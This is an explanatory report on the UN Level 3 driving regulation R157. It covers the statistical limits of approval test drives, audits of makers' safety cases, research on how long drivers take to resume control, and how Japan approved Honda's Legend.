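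During the drive, instruments record at least 13 quantities, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from surrounding vehicles. The authority checks following gaps, the room left for others in lane changes and drift within the lane against the figures in the regulation. For most other behaviour, including sudden braking for no reason and cooperation with merging drivers, a qualitative judgement is enough. A collision does not automatically fail the car, but the authority must use the data from the collision to judge whether the car could have prevented it.

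None of the first four supplements to the 01 series concerns these tests, judging by the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs.

### What sixteen hours can show

Sixteen hours at a constant 130 km/h would cover 2,080 kilometres. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving *d* kilometres without one is e^(−*rd*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rd* is about 3. By this "rule of three", a crash-free drive of *d* kilometres rules out only rates above about 3/*d*, with 95 per cent confidence.

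| Crash-free drive | Distance (km) | Highest crash rate it fails to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at a constant 130 km/h | 2,080 | One per 693 km |
| 5 hours at 55 km/h and 10 hours at 130 km/h | 1,575 | One per 525 km |
| The Hungarian trial | 1,350 | One per 450 km |
| 5 hours at 55 km/h, for a system that works only in congestion | 275 | One per 92 km |

A car that crashed once every 693 kilometres would crash almost twice a month if driven 15,000 kilometres a year. It would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing the longest of these drives without a crash.

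Human drivers do far better than that, so a comparison with them needs far more distance. If they crashed once in every million kilometres of motorway, for example, showing that a car does no worse would take three million crash-free kilometres, or more than two and a half years of continuous driving at 130 km/h. Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone are rarer, so the distance needed grows in proportion. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 cars driving for 225 years, which is about twelve million times as much driving as the 16-hour drive.

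The stated purpose of Annex 6 is to assess the system in its operating environment and find areas that need a closer look, not to measure crash rates. Sixteen hours of driving suit that purpose when a fault is frequent. A fault that occurs on average once every five hours has about a 96 per cent chance of appearing in 16 hours, but one that occurs once every hundred hours would be missed in 85 per cent of such drives. If that rarer fault were needless hard braking and 10,000 cars each used the system for an hour a day, there would be about a hundred such braking events a day.

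The repeated scenarios have the same limits. If a car handles all ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the same confidence level. A failure rate close to that would probably have been obvious on the track, where the technical service can repeat a manoeuvre as often as it likes. For rare faults and situations, the authority depends on the maker's own test kilometres and simulations, which it sees in the document audit.

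## Auditing the maker's safety case and reporting after sale

Under Annex 4 of R157, the maker prepares a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits both the safety case and the maker.

Auditing the maker's safety case is a method older than automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) lists a March 2020 draft of the annex titled "audit/CEL", where "CEL" is apparently short for complex electronics. The UN braking regulation for cars, R13-H, has a similar annex, and in both texts paragraph 3.4.4 covers the maker's analysis of what happens when something goes wrong.

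### Three sets of documents

| Part | Contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Brief answers on a set form about operating conditions, sensors, warnings and fallback | The authority, as part of the approval |
| Formal documentation package | Functions, components, software architecture, limits of operation, safety concept | The authority, for at least ten years after production ends |
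| Confidential analysis data | Hazard analyses, validation plans and results | The maker, for ten years after production ends |

The formal package lists every variable the system senses, with its working range, and any automated function that is installed in the car but switched off. For each sensor, it gives the surrounding material, the surface finish and the tolerance on the mounting angle.

The maker keeps the confidential part, but the authority may inspect it, for instance at the maker's engineering offices. So even if the KBA had released its file on the Mercedes-Benz system, the file would probably not have included the hazard analyses.

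### What counts as unreasonable risk

The maker must declare that its system is free from unreasonable risks. R157 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for the people in the car and other road users, that is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The maker must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

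A system can pass one test and fail the other. If it never runs into the car ahead but hits more pedestrians than human drivers do, its overall record may still be better than theirs, and the scenario test catches the problem. A system can also do better than human drivers in a scenario but have more crashes overall. If careful drivers meet 100 dangerous cut-ins per million kilometres and crash in 1 per cent of them, they have one crash. An automated car may crash in only 0.5 per cent of dangerous cut-ins, but if it leaves such large gaps that 250 drivers cut in dangerously over the same distance, it has 1.25 crashes.

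R157 sets no number for either demand, and gives no crash rate for human drivers, confidence level or complete list of scenarios. The maker proposes its own acceptance criteria, and the authority judges whether they are appropriate. Both demands also refer only to manually driven vehicles and omit "competently and carefully". Ordinary traffic includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a maker that took the demands literally could aim lower than the definition requires.

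Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, note that R157 explains "unreasonable" but never defines "risk". Engineers usually use "risk" to mean the probability of harm combined with its severity. R157 does not specify which harms count, so a maker could compare its system with a human driver on accidents, traffic offences or the effect on traffic flow.

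They also note that R157 does not tie the human benchmark to the system's operational design domain, as the EU's rules for Level 4 vehicles do. They call this a minor weakness, but it could decide whether a system passes. If careful drivers had one crash per million kilometres on motorways and three on all roads, a motorway system with two would fail against the motorway figure and pass against the all-roads figure.

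Nolte and colleagues find the UN text generally consistent and clear enough for developers, largely because it accepts that some risk will remain. They contrast it with German rules for driverless vehicles, some of which require that operation never endanger anyone and, read literally, would prohibit such vehicles altogether.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to make the standard more concrete without writing a number into the regulation. Authorities can publish "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods of proof that they will accept. A maker may use another method if it demonstrates an equivalent level of safety, and the authority may then add it to the list.

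### A blocked sensor, from analysis to test

Annex 4 requires the maker to look from two directions for hazards such as slush covering a Level 3 car's forward radar on a winter motorway.

In a top-down analysis, engineers start with a dangerous outcome, such as the car failing to brake for a stationary vehicle, and trace everything that could cause it. They usually draw a fault tree, and in this example one branch should end at a covered radar. In a bottom-up analysis, they consider how each component could fail and what would follow. A radar, for example, might send its signal late or not at all. The annex also names a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions even where no part has failed.

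The bottom-up analysis can easily miss slush because the radar still works as designed. It receives no useful echo and may report an empty road. R157 therefore separates functional safety, which concerns faults in the electronics, such as a cut radar cable, from operational safety, which concerns hazards without a fault, such as slush, fog, missed detections and foreseeable misuse.

In January 2022, a car lost a tyre and hit a stationary lorry in a fatal crash. According to the UK's account to the working party, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car's anti-lock brakes had responded to the tyre loss in a way that prevented effective braking. The coroner concluded that the anti-lock system had worked as intended, but had taken the fastest-turning wheel as its reference for the car's speed. The UK now wants R13-H to require makers to analyse faults in other parts that affect the brakes. Annex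 4 of R157 already requires inspections to cover interactions with braking and steering.

Once the maker has identified the slush hazard, it has to show that the car will detect a blocked radar. This is difficult on a quiet road, where a blocked radar can give the same readings as a clear lane. A maker might compare the radar with the camera, or check that the radar still picks up the guard rail. R157 doesn't prescribe a method, but it requires the car to slow down as its detection range shrinks. If the range of a 130 km/h system halved to 75 metres, the car could travel at no more than 90 km/h.

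If the radar becomes useless, the car must hand control to the driver, and something else must monitor the road in the meantime. A single sensor failure does not normally count as severe, so the car must still wait ten seconds before starting its minimum risk manoeuvre. The maker's documents must explain how the car handles the loss of radar and specifically cover dust, water and packed ice.

The authority then checks whether the argument is logical and whether the maker has built the system as described. On the track, testers could cover the radar and see whether the car slows down, warns the driver and hands over control. They must also simulate an internal fault in at least one unit by feeding false signals into the system.

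Annex 4 does not allow the authority to test several unit failures at once. The regulation gives no reason, but a plausible one is the number of combinations, since a system with 30 units has 30 single failures and 435 pairs. Slush tends to cover several sensors together, yet a test that blocks only the radar could miss this more dangerous case. A technical service might argue that two dirty sensors have not "failed" and test them together as a weather condition. Otherwise only the maker's analysis covers the combination.

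The authority may also never look at slush, because it checks only selected hazards. Suppose a maker's analysis lists 200 hazards and the reasoning is flawed for ten of them. If the authority checked ten hazards at random, it would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw. Good auditors do better by using their experience to choose the hazards where the reasoning looks weakest.

### Simulation as evidence

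Simulation can reproduce situations too dangerous to stage, such as a pile-up at 130 km/h. Annex 4 allows it for checking the safety concept, but not as a replacement for the physical tests in Annexes 5 and 6. The maker must state what its simulator covers, show that it is valid for the scenario in question and compare its output with physical tests. The authority may also compare the output with the track and road results itself.

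R157 does not specify how closely simulation and track results must agree. If a simulated car stops three metres behind an obstacle and the real car stops two metres behind it, the one-metre error hardly matters. The same error would make the simulator useless for a cut-in where the car avoids a collision by half a metre. Agreement on the track also provides little assurance about scenarios that nobody has staged, where a maker most needs simulation.

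UN delegates are still working on this problem for vehicle regulations in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the questions still open after a workshop on virtual testing included how qualified authorities and technical services must be, how to grade a simulator's credibility, and how large a safety margin its uncertainty requires. The UK and the European Commission have made a proposal based on the ADS regulation, and OICA has made its own.

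### How much weight the audit can bear

An audit can cover more situations than a track test, which checks one situation at one speed. For example, a sound argument about how the car detects blocked sensors applies whether slush, mud or a plastic bag is blocking them. If the auditors doubt the argument, they can have the technical service test that point.

But the maker supplies the evidence, chooses which scenarios to analyse, and has an interest in the outcome. UN delegates have no common catalogue of scenarios to compare with the maker's list, and a workshop in 2026 ruled out creating one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A proposed working group would instead help countries share what they learn from incident investigations, and would report within two years of its approval.

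Annex 4 requires auditors to be competent in ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. The law does not directly require makers to follow ISO 26262. Autonomous Vehicle International describes it as accepted best practice that companies apply to varying degrees, and notes that the ALKS regulation refers to it without explicitly mandating it. An auditor may therefore assess a maker against a standard the maker did not have to follow.

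Authorities do not fully trust one another's audits either. Under two related UN regulations, R155 on cyber security and R156 on software updates, an authority certifies the maker's management system before it approves the vehicle. Several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of these certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The industry objects to proposals that would make each maker use one authority for certificates and approvals, because many use several. R157 avoids the dispute by treating the safety management system as part of the vehicle approval, which other countries must accept.

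According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), the main risk of bad evidence under type approval arises before the sale, in tests, delegated inspections and dossiers. An authority that has accepted a flawed safety case under R157 therefore needs post-sale reports as much as an American regulator does.

### Monitoring and reporting after the sale

When the authority approves a car, it accepts the remaining risk for the car's entry into service, but the maker remains responsible for the car's safety over its lifetime. Annex 4 therefore requires the maker to have a safety management system, a set of company procedures that runs from design to scrapping. The departments responsible for functional safety, operational safety and cyber security must have working communication channels, suppliers must have comparable systems, and independent internal auditors must periodically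 check that staff follow the procedures.

The maker must also monitor crashes and other safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, correct weaknesses and update the cars. For example, this monitoring should reveal if slush repeatedly leads to late handovers in one cold country. The data storage system can help by showing whether the driver or the system was in control, but the maker is responsible for the analysis.

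The maker must report critical incidents, such as a collision with another road user, to the approval authority. The rule is badly drafted in the United Nations text of the 01 series, where the sentence breaks off after "when critical incidents" and sets no deadline. The rule also does not require the authority to tell the other countries where the car is on sale.

OICA itself proposed a remedy in January 2026, modelled on R171, the regulation for supervised driver assistance. Authorities would upload information about corrective action to DETA, the secure database they use to exchange approval documents. This would help authorities in other countries, but not the public. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the April version covers the information makers report about critical incidents and gives the authority 14 days to upload it in English. DETA held about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities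 at the last report. GlobalAutoRegs lists adaptations for R157 among the changes to DETA planned for early 2027.

R157 does not require the authority to recheck a maker's safety management system at fixed intervals. In May 2026, Germany and the UK proposed that makers should demonstrate at least every three years that the system still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September the UK, speaking also for Germany, presented a formal version that would align R157 with R171. The working party supported it, and WP.29 is due to vote in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, as the UK explained, the change would apply when an authority extends an approval. A maker that never sought an extension would presumably not be affected.

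A software update can change a car's behaviour more than a worn part can. A maker must hold an approval under R156 for its update procedures and give the software covered by the R157 approval an identification number, the R157SWIN. If the car does not store this number, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority. The maker may list the parameters that identify which cars can take an update, but the authority does not have to verify that list.

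An update that made the car slower to recognise a blocked radar would be a modification of the approved type. If the authority expected no appreciable harm, it could revise the documents. If it wanted more tests, it would extend the approval, and for a larger change it could require a new one. For a revision, R157 also requires that "the foot controls still meet the requirements", a phrase evidently left over from another regulation. In May 2026 the UK proposed deleting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

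The maker's duties become less certain once it stops building the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends. It gave R155 and R171 as examples, but Annex 4 of R157 also applies until the end of a vehicle's life. Germany further asked who would look after the cars' safety if the maker closed down, since no company would then be left to monitor incidents or issue updates.

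## Experiments on drivers taking back control

R157 gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, the car's request that the driver take back control. Researchers have timed drivers in well over a hundred experiments, and the average driver touches the controls long before ten seconds are up. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how long the slowest drivers take and how well a driver understands the traffic by then.

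### Time to the first steering or braking

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. The studies yielded 520 average times, ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds.

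Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.3 seconds to the time drivers took to take back control. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added only 0.3 seconds. Closed eyes added 1.2 seconds, though that figure comes from five studies at most. Drivers reacted about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, which supports R157's requirement that a request include one or the other from the start.

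The average of 19.8 seconds comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers given more time take longer, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Averages also hide the few drivers who take far longer than the rest, and the spread grows with the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that these outliers determine the crash risk, and that they cannot tell from their data how many seconds are safe.

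*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, in which researchers recommend 5 to 15 seconds of warning. The average recommendation is almost 8.7 seconds, which is 6 seconds longer than a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. R157's minimum is slightly longer than this average.

Liang and colleagues doubt that any fixed warning time suits everyone. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. Too much warning can also be a problem, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. R157 leaves room for warnings based on such predictions, since its ten seconds is only a minimum.

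### A test of the ten seconds

The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment designed with R157 in mind. Ninety-seven drivers used simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The car drove itself for two to four minutes at a time while the driver did one of six activities, or nothing. It then prompted the driver to take over, at 109 km/h because of roadworks or at 60 km/h because a traffic jam had cleared. Drivers had 30 seconds to respond, and the researchers did not tell them about the ten-second rule.

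| Activity before the request | Average takeover time in seconds, Loughborough (standard deviation) | Average takeover time in seconds, UCL (standard deviation) | Drivers who fully put the activity away, Loughborough | Drivers who fully put the activity away, UCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (roadworks) | 3.6 (2.0) | 3.1 (2.1) | | |
| Drinking water | 3.9 (1.9) | 3.1 (1.9) | 88% | 88% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.3 (3.4) | 96% | 90% |
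| Film on a mounted phone | 4.6 (2.5) | 4.3 (3.4) | 44% | 16% |
| Pretending to eat popcorn | 4.6 (2.5) | 4.0 (3.1) | 79% | 81% |
| Word or number puzzle | 4.7 (2.7) | 4.4 (2.2) | 83% | 80% |
| Game on a handheld phone | 5.3 (3.5) | 4.6 (3.2) | 83% | 12% |

The averages are all at most about half of the ten seconds R157 allows. But one driver needed 24.4 seconds after reading a magazine, and a few took as long as 15 seconds with nothing to put down. Reaction times often follow a log-normal curve, with a long tail of slow responses. If that curve is fitted to the figures in the table, about 6 per cent of drivers would take more than ten seconds after the magazine at UCL, and about 9 per cent after the handheld phone at Loughborough. The drivers had 30 seconds and were told to take over when they felt ready, so some of the slow ones could probably have been faster.

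Many drivers at UCL started driving with the film or the game still running. The results may have differed between the sites because any steering or pedal input gave the driver control at UCL, whereas drivers at Loughborough first had to say "Ready to drive". This is only a guess, since the Loughborough group had only 24 drivers, but it would be useful to test because R157 does not require the car to stop a film on the driver's own phone.

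### Control before understanding

A driver who has taken back the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane. The Department for Transport found that drivers rarely checked their mirrors after the request to take back control and looked mostly at the road and the speedometer. 17 per cent of drivers at UCL and 10 per cent at Loughborough did not adjust their speed to the new situation within the 30 seconds allowed.

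In the roadworks scene, drivers at UCL took 14 to 19 seconds on average to slow to the target speed, depending on the activity, and those at Loughborough took 3 to 5 seconds. UCL drivers who had been doing nothing took 18.9 seconds, longer than after any activity except the handheld game, although the department partly attributes the times to the activities in its summary. The simulator, or the way each site ran the test, evidently mattered more than what the drivers had been doing.

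*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) reports an experiment on a public road near Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a second person drove it from the back seat using hidden controls. The 30 participants, all Volvo Cars employees, could bring a phone or a magazine and had six seconds to take over by pressing two buttons.

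While the car seemed to drive itself, drivers looked at the road 41 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent when driving manually. One second after the request to take over, only 8 per cent were looking at the road, because the instrument display had drawn their eyes. Their gaze returned to its usual pattern only after about 15 seconds, nine seconds after the deadline. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 200 metres in that time. Part of the delay may be due to the display's shrinking bar, which drew repeated glances, so a better design might shorten the delay.

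Drivers also take longer to steer steadily than to make their first response. In 540 simulator takeovers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.9 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. Pressing the button never took more than 5.6 seconds, but regaining control took up to 21.2 seconds.

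Understanding the surrounding traffic may be the slowest part of taking back control. The Department for Transport cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. Drivers need a nearly complete picture of the traffic to change lanes before roadworks, but not to stay in their lane.

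### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators more reliable for identifying what delays drivers' responses than for measuring the delay in seconds. The measured times can also be too long or too short. Drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because a simulated crash hurts nobody. But participants know that a request to take over is coming, and they respond about a second faster to the second request. Researchers have also left people who never responded out of the average.

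In everyday use, a commuter might read for an hour after months without a difficult handover, whereas the British drivers waited four minutes at most. Many everyday takeovers also begin without any request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines Level 2 cars in ordinary traffic, where drivers often step in on their own initiative. Because there was no request to measure from, the study measured from the moment the assistance switched off.

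None of these experiments can measure how often rare failures happen. Even if all 97 British drivers had completed all eight drives without a dangerous takeover, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one in 260, and the limit would be looser if some drivers are consistently worse than others. At one in 260, 10,000 cars with one transition demand each per day would have almost 40 dangerous takeovers a day.

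The cars may already be recording better data. A manufacturer that collected the logs from R157's data storage system could measure, to within about a second, how long its customers take to retake control, including the slow ones. It could not tell from the logs whether they understood the traffic.

### Drivers who doze

Automation can make people sleepy even when they have to keep watching. In three simulator studies with 59 people, *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared 48-minute drives in which participants either drove or supervised a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. Supervising brought out sleepiness that driving had masked. Reading or watching videos may reduce this sleepiness. The Department for Transport cites an experiment in which 6 per cent of people who did so showed drowsiness, against 27 per cent of those who supervised the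 car.

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, let 24 drivers fall asleep in a simulator after they had slept about four hours the night before. The drivers lay back in a reclining seat for 20, 40 or 60 minutes before the car woke them, raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Scalp electrodes recorded how deeply they slept.

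Drivers woken from the lightest stage of sleep took over much later than those who were already awake. After deeper sleep the delay was smaller and not statistically significant, but these drivers made more errors once they were driving. Takeover time alone would therefore not have identified the more dangerous group. Tomzig and colleagues recommend either not waking people from deeper sleep to drive or giving them time to recover first. They note that aviation guidelines require pilots to stay off duty for 15 to 20 minutes after a nap.

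R157 does not permit the driver to sleep, and relies on signs such as blinking to detect it. These signs are better evidence that a driver is conscious than that they are ready to take back control. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* reports that a relaxed person blinks about ten times a minute and a drowsy one less often. Someone who blinks only five times a minute still blinks two or three times, on average, in R157's 30-second window, and if the blinks came at random, the chance of seeing at least one would be 92 per cent. A system that only checked for a blink would accept most drowsy drivers, so it would have to measure the blink rate or how long the eyes stay closed. Conscious head movements have the same weakness, since a drowsy person can turn their head.

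Heart rate is also a poor measure of alertness after waking. Tomzig and colleagues found that heart rate rose after drivers woke from deeper sleep, perhaps because of stress, while their brains still showed signs of sleep. A monitor that treated a fast pulse as a sign of alertness would have misjudged the drivers who made more errors.

Liang and colleagues regard the driver's physical readiness and gaze as the best-established predictors of takeover time. At Level 3, however, a driver may legitimately be holding a book in both hands and looking at it, so these signs are more useful for deciding how much warning to give than for deciding whether the driver is available. Eye tracking in the laboratory also fails for some people, and a car on sale has to work for them too. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used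 eye movements from the five seconds before a takeover to predict reaction times, but had valid data for only 27 of their 42 participants.

In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to take over. Working memory was the main predictor of who avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Cameras cannot measure working memory, and R157 does not require it to be measured.

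### When the driver is late

In some experiments, the automation drives towards crashed vehicles blocking the lane, and a driver who reacts too late hits them. A car that meets R157 keeps driving during a transition demand and would stop for such an obstacle by itself. A driver who takes longer than ten seconds to take back control may trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre but has not yet caused a collision, so the 6 per cent figure for magazine readers is not a crash rate.

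If a driver responds to a takeover request after 12 seconds and the car begins braking at 4 m/s² after ten, the car has slowed by 29 km/h when the driver takes over. That is awkward in fast traffic, but recoverable. If the slowest British driver had been in such a car at 60 km/h, the car would have been stationary for ten seconds by the time the driver took control.

R157's safeguards work for slow drivers but do much less for hasty ones, who take the wheel after three seconds and end automated driving before they know why the car asked them to take over. A longer minimum warning time would not help hasty drivers, because they don't use the time they already have. The car cannot make them wait either, since R157 lets the driver override it. Clearer information might help. The Department for Transport suggests that the display should explain the reason for the request, and that drivers need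 explicit instructions to put everything down and look around first.

Driving instruction could also cover this. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a car with a concealed driver. Their study, *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, was meant to help licensing bodies work out how to examine people who use these systems.

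### Stopping in a live lane

If the driver never responds, the car stops, which endangers the traffic behind it. The UK government acknowledged this danger when it assessed ALKS, and proposed a legal duty on drivers to respond to a transition demand. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the minimal risk condition in which such a manoeuvre ends is only the least risky state available at that moment and may not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not minimised the risk.

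Stopping makes sense if other vehicles can adapt to a stationary one, but *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions that assumption. The assumption is weakest on an open motorway, where the alert driver in R157's model 1 would need about 140 metres to stop from 130 km/h. On a clear day, drivers can see hazard lights from much further away, but not through fog or when a lorry ahead blocks their view until it swerves at the last moment.

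Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some of them, such as fog banks, heavy rain and sudden ice, also make the stop more dangerous, because they make it harder for the vehicles behind to see the stationary car or to stop in time.

Automatic braking in those vehicles offers only partial protection. Lorries approved to the older version of R131, which may hit a stationary car at 60 km/h, will remain on the road for years. On a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 250 would come up behind the stopped car in ten minutes, and each would have to brake or change lanes. The 01 series reduces this exposure where the car can reach the hard shoulder.

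Once the car has stopped, somebody has to move it. Kröger and Brettin, who mainly studied cars with remote operators, found very little in regulations about what should happen after the stop. Under R157, the driver who has just failed to respond to the warnings has to move the car. A driver who was asleep should have some time to recover before driving, but a live motorway lane is a bad place to do that.

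## How Japan approved Honda's system

Japan wrote its own rules for Level 3 cars while the UN working party was still drafting R157, and in November 2020 it approved Honda's Legend saloon under those rules. Other countries therefore had no duty to recognise the approval. But many figures in the Japanese standard match those in R157, and Japanese officials helped lead the groups that drafted the UN text.

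### The change in the law

Japan made Level 3 and then Level 4 automated driving legal by amending existing laws, as Nagoya University's *日本の現行の自動運転法制* (2026) explains, and has no single act on the subject. The main law for Level 3 is the Road Transport Vehicle Act. According to Honda (2020), the amended act took effect on 1 April 2020 and added automated driving equipment to the list of equipment that must meet national safety standards.

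The ministry official Yoshitaka Tada (2020), in *自動運転の実現に向けた国土交通省自動車局の取組み*, sets out the legal definition. The equipment must be able to do everything the driver does, from perceiving and predicting to deciding and operating the controls, under conditions the transport minister sets for it. It must also include a recorder.

Under R157 the maker declares the operational design domain, whereas in Japan the maker must apply for it. *道路運送車両の保安基準等の一部を改正する省令等について* (2020), from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes the procedure. The maker states the places, weather and traffic in which the equipment is meant to work and submits evidence that it would meet the standards under those conditions. The minister then grants the conditions, and can revoke them if the maker obtained them dishonestly.

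A parallel change to traffic law lets the driver do other things while the equipment drives, as long as they stay ready to take over. Kagawa Prefectural Police were more cautious, telling drivers in the leaflet *自動運転車（自動運転レベル３）が走行できるようになります。* (2020) that they still had a duty to drive safely during automated driving.

Honda's own advice was less clear. Honda (2021) said in its launch announcement that the driver could watch television or a DVD on the navigation screen, but asked drivers in a footnote to pay "constant attention to your surroundings". The footnote covers the whole package of driving functions, most of which are Level 2 and do require constant attention. A driver who also followed it when using the Level 3 function would gain little from that function.

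### The Japanese standard and R157

MLIT published its standards on 31 March 2020, twelve weeks before WP.29 adopted R157. Its detailed requirements for motorway systems are in *高速道路等における低速自動運行装置を備える自動車の技術基準* (2020). The table compares these requirements and the related rules on recorders and testing with the original R157.

| Subject | Japanese rules, April 2020 | R157 as adopted, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
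| Vehicles | Passenger cars; goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes | Passenger cars |
| Maximum speed | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Following distance at 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 26.7 m |
| Forward detection range | At least 46 m | At least 46 m |
| Time before the minimum risk manoeuvre | At least 10 s | At least 10 s |
| Braking in that manoeuvre | Normally up to 4 m/s² | Normally up to 4 m/s² |
| Signs that the driver is available | Two within 30 s | Two within 30 s |
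| Start of a transition demand | Visual signal; sound or vibration optional | Visual signal with sound, vibration or both |
| Cut-ins | General ban on preventable collisions | The same ban, plus a formula |
| Human benchmark | None | Competent and careful driver |
| Track tests | "Appropriate" methods, such as tests with a real car | Six tests |
| Drive on public roads | Not mandatory | Mandatory |
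| Simulation | Mandatory | Allowed in the audit |
| Audit | Under an annex of the UN steering regulation, R79 | Under R157's own annex |
| Recorder capacity | Six months or 2,500 entries | No minimum |

The two texts match on more driving behaviour than the table shows. Both contain the same following gap for each speed, the same definition of an imminent collision and the same one-second limit on leaving the driver's seat. Two teams working separately would not have chosen all the same numbers.

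Under the Japanese standard, a transition demand could be a silent visual signal for up to four seconds, after which it had to include a vibration or another signal the driver could feel. This small difference could matter to a driver who is reading. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers react more slowly to purely visual requests.

The day after WP.29 adopted R157, MLIT's *自動運行装置（レベル３）に係る国際基準が初めて成立しました* (2020) described Japan's national standard as equivalent in content to R157. The two standards set nearly the same requirements for how the car must behave, but they differ in how the maker must prove compliance. The Japanese standard required the maker to show by simulation that no foreseeable and preventable collision would occur. It had no counterpart to R157's cut-in formula and did not define "preventable", so the maker and the examiners had to agree on what the word meant.

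The drafting schedule probably explains the gap. MLIT consulted the public on its standards in December 2019, according to its *自動運行装置の保安基準等の概要（省令・告示等）*. In Geneva, the driver model, the track tests and the audit annex were still in draft in the first three months of 2020. The ministry evidently found the rules on driving behaviour mature enough to adopt, but not the rules on proving compliance. For the audit, it used R79, which already had a suitable annex.

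### Japan's part in drafting the UN text

According to MLIT's June 2020 announcement, an official of Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory, a public testing institute, was vice-chair of the working party on automated vehicles and co-chaired the group on certifying them. A ministry official co-chaired the group on automated steering, and another member of the laboratory co-chaired the groups on cyber security and data recorders. Japan and the European Commission jointly chaired the group on emergency braking, according to Tada's slides, so Japan had a leading post in both families of regulation.

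Some of R157's central ideas seem to have come from Japan. MLIT's *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* credits Japan with proposing that an automated car be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The ministry tends to present Japan as a leader in this field, but the JRC's slides also attribute the first driver model to Japan.

The ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions also has a Japanese precedent. According to slides by Honda (2021), the government's safety guidelines require that a system cause no preventable injury "that is reasonably foreseen". MLIT issued those guidelines in September 2018, almost two years before WP.29 adopted R157. Part of what Japan had in common with the UN draft in 2020 may therefore have been Japan's own contribution to it.

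The recorder may be another case. Japan's standard and the footnote in R157 both give the figures 2,500 entries and six months, so the unnamed country whose study the footnote cites may well be Japan.

### The approval of 11 November 2020

Japan's national type approval is called type designation. MLIT's *世界初！ 自動運転車（レベル３）の型式指定を行いました* (2020) announced the designation of the Legend with its Level 3 system, Traffic Jam Pilot, after the traffic safety laboratory had examined whether the car met the standards. Laboratory staff had co-chaired three of the UN groups, so the examiners had colleagues who knew the reasoning behind the rules. This also meant that one institution both helped write the rules and judged the first car against similar ones.

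According to slides that Honda (2024) prepared for Japan's Digital Agency, the approval of automated equipment involves tests with a real car, simulation tests and an audit in which the maker discloses development information. The slides also list the recorder, a certificate for the company's cyber security management and the document that grants the operating conditions. They mark public-road tests as not mandatory. The ministry's announcement gives no test results, such as how many cut-ins the laboratory staged or how close they were.

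MLIT had a reason not to wait for R157, since a government roadmap aimed to put Level 3 cars on motorways by around 2020. The announcement refers to that target. Waiting would have delayed Honda by at least ten weeks and added R157's cut-in formula, six track tests and a drive in traffic to the requirements. Honda planned to launch the car by the end of March 2021.

MLIT had promised to adopt the UN rules promptly once they were agreed, and it deleted its own national standard on 25 December 2020, six weeks after approving the Legend. But MLIT's *道路運送車両の保安基準第2章及び第3章の規定の適用関係の整理のため必要な事項を定める告示* (2023) lets types designated by 30 June 2022 keep following the earlier rules, with no end date, so Honda could go on building the Legend without showing that it met R157.

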